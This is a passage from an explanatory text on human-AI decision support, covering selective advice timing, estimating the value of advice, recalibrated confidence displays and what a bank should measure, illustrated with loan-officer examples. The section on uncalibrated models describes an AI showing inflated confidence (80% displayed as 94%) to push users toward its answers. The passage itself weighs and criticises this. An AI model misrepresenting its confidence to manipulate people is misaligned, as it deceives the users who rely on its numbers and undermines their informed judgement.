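People did significantly better with selective advice than with constant advice, although they saw the algorithm's estimate in only 37% of cases. The gain of 0.011 is modest. The result in the last row requires knowing the outcome in advance, so no real system could match it, but it suggests that better timing could improve results much more.

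The acceptance rates suggest that acceptance is not a fixed trait. People accepted advice at more than twice the rate when it appeared at random times as when it always appeared, so the better timing can't explain most of the difference. Within the random group, those who happened to see less advice also accepted more of it. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, but note that other factors could have contributed to the gap between groups. For example, people who always saw the algorithm's estimates learned to give similar ones, which may have left differences too small to be worth correcting.

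This imitation made people less likely to give some of their more accurate estimates. People without advice gave a risk of zero in 10.5% of their estimates, and those estimates were more accurate than their average. The algorithm never gave zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. People who received selective advice still gave zero 11% of the time.

Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, people with selective advice wrongly labelled 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% for people with constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% with constant advice. This may be because the model was trained to predict whether the person's or the algorithm's estimate would be closer to the outcome. Most defendants keep to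 their terms, so the lower estimate is usually closer, even if the higher one is a better estimate of the risk. The model will therefore tend to show the algorithm's estimate when it is lower than the person's. A court that cared more about missed violations would need a different training target.

#### Measuring the effect of advice directly

For each kind of case, Giacchetta and colleagues estimate how often people are wrong without the advice, r₀, and with it, r₁. The value of showing the advice is r₀ − r₁. They don't model acceptance separately, because r₁ already includes the errors people make by ignoring good advice or following bad advice. They prove that the best policy is to show advice on the cases where r₀ − r₁ is highest, up to the share of cases the budget allows, and never where it is negative.

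Nobody can decide the same case both with and without advice under identical conditions, so the method uses at least two people for each case, one with advice and one without. The resulting policy suits the average user rather than a particular officer. It would not account for the difference between an officer who is excellent on farm loans and a colleague who is poor at them.

Errors in the estimates can make the policy worse than showing nothing, but Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on the harm. The increase in the error rate is at most

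√B × e − λB,

where B is the share of cases with advice, e is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated value, and λ is the smallest estimated value at which the software shows advice. Suppose it shows advice on 25% of cases and the typical error is 10 percentage points. With λ = 0, the policy could add up to 5 points to the error rate. With λ at 10 points, the limit is 2.5, and with λ at 20 points, the policy can't do worse on average than no advice. A cautious bank can therefore protect itself by demanding a large estimated benefit, though it would have to estimate e as well.

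In their two user studies, people did at least as well when the software chose where to show advice as when they chose for themselves, and whether they did better depended on the task. The advantage may have been limited because people followed automatic advice less than advice they had asked for. A designer who measures r₁ with advice on request could therefore overestimate the value of showing it automatically.

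### Changing the confidence that people see

A designer can also change only the displayed confidence and keep the recommendation and its timing the same. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli and colleagues used thousands of interactions to model how people combine AI advice with their own judgement, then looked for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers. Across four tasks with images, text and tables, they found that an AI can help people more if it appears more confident than its accuracy justifies, even if its original confidence was calibrated.

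In the fact-checking experiment, participants gave their own evidence about twice the weight it deserved relative to the AI's, so a display that doubles the AI's log-odds would restore the balance. It would show 80% as 94%, because odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1. The participant in the earlier example, who wrongly rejected the AI's answer after seeing the unadjusted 80%, would arrive at 67% after seeing 94% and accept the answer. The correct figure is 61%, so the decision would be right, but the participant would be somewhat too sure of it.

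The same display would mislead someone who already weighs evidence well. Suppose this person's own research gives a statement a 15% chance of being true, and the AI gives it 80%. Combining the two correctly gives 41%, so she should reject the AI's answer. If the display shows 94% instead, she arrives at 74% and accepts it. A designer would therefore need to fit the adjustment to each user, or at least to each group of similar users.

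#### If people notice

People who see correct answers can discover that advice marked 94% is right only 80% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the benefit of exaggeration would then disappear. Someone who felt cheated might discount the AI further and end up worse off than with an honest display. Exaggeration would last longest where people are least able to check the advice. Fact-checkers who saw the answer after every statement could discover the exaggeration quickly, but a loan officer who waits years for outcomes might not.

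Altered confidence is also deceptive if the screen presents it as the chance of being right. An officer who tells an applicant that the system was 94% sure unknowingly passes on a false statement. She may also use the number for other purposes, such as setting an interest rate or deciding which files to send to a colleague, and the adjustment could make those decisions worse. Good average results don't remove this objection, because the officer is responsible for the decision and has not agreed to have her evidence altered.

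Disclosure would make the display honest but might remove its effect. A bank could label the number as a "recommendation strength" and explain that it allows for people's tendency to overrate their own judgement. The bank would need to test whether people still respond to it as intended.

#### Matching the AI's confidence to the person's

An AI's stated confidence can also be made more useful without exaggerating it. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* defines a property called alignment, which roughly means that if both the AI and the person are more confident in an outcome for one group of cases than for another, that outcome is at least as likely in the first group. The paper proves that when this holds, there is always a best policy in which people trust the AI more as its confidence rises.

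The 150 invented loan files from earlier violate the condition. In 50 of them, the officer estimated a 40% chance of repayment (listed in the table as "default, 60%"). The system gave 20 of these borrowers an 80% chance, and none of them repaid. It gave the other 30 a 40% chance, and 20 of them repaid. So when the officer is pessimistic, a higher estimate from the system means the borrower is less likely to repay, which no sensible officer would guess from two calibrated numbers.

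According to the paper, it is enough to calibrate the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence. In the terms of Nalisnick and colleagues, this is calibration with a finer grouping of the cases. For the loan files, it gives:

| Officer's chance of repayment | System's original chance | Files | System's new chance | Correct if she follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 100% | 80 |
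| 80% | 40% | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| 40% | 40% | 30 | 67% | 20 |

A person who follows the new numbers gets 140 of the 150 files right, compared with 110 for either party alone and 90 for the 0.75 rule. Such a large gain would be rare with real data. The paper's data from four tasks suggest that people decide better when the two confidences are better aligned, but a comparison between tasks is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the alignment.

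Unlike the exaggerated display, the new number is true. But to produce it, the system must first ask the officer how confident she is, or predict her confidence. The number already includes her judgement, so if she sees "repay, 67%" and lowers it because she had thought 40%, she counts her own opinion twice and may reject good advice. This is difficult to explain to someone used to treating the AI as a second opinion.

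### What to measure first

These methods need less data than their variety suggests. A bank could begin with a trial in which officers record their own answer and confidence on each file before seeing the recommendation, and then record their final answer. It should use past loans with known outcomes, so that mistakes do no harm. From this one set of records it can calculate:

- how accurate the officers are alone, by type of loan and by self-confidence;
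- how often they accept advice that contradicts them, by model confidence and type of loan;
- how often they accept such advice when it is right and when it is wrong;
- how long they take to resolve a disagreement.

The bank can measure acceptance only on files where the officer's first answer differs from the AI's. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases, so the bank would need roughly 300 files to get 100 disagreements. If asking officers to answer before they see the advice is impractical or changes how they work, the bank can instead show advice on a random half of the files and compare accuracy between the two halves.

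A hundred disagreements give only a rough estimate of the acceptance rate. If the officers accept 70 of the 100, the true rate is probably between 61% and 79%. Dividing the data by confidence and type of loan makes each figure less certain. The disagreements should also come from several officers, because the radiologists who worked with the blood-clot software differed widely.

Designers may need only rough data on the people they advise. For a sequence of decisions, they can make a safe plan if they know a lower limit on how often people accept advice. For selective advice, Noti and Chen needed only a record of people's answers without AI, which many organizations already have. A bank has such a record if its officers noted their decisions before it bought the software, though the record will lack outcomes for the applicants they turned down.

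Choosing between two models can take even less data. Model B, from the earlier examples, is better than model A unless officers accept low-confidence advice more than 52% as often as high-confidence advice. If they accept 70 of 100 high-confidence recommendations that contradict them and 25 of 100 low-confidence ones, the ratio is 36%, and those 200 disagreements are fairly strong evidence for B. If they accept 35 of the low-confidence ones, the ratio is 50%, and the data don't show clearly which model is better. But at those rates the two models differ by only about 0.001 points per file, so the bank would lose almost nothing by choosing the wrong one.

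The bank should measure the acceptance rate again after it changes the advice. In Noti and Chen's experiment, a designer who planned the selective system using the acceptance rate for constant advice would have withheld advice that people were willing to take.
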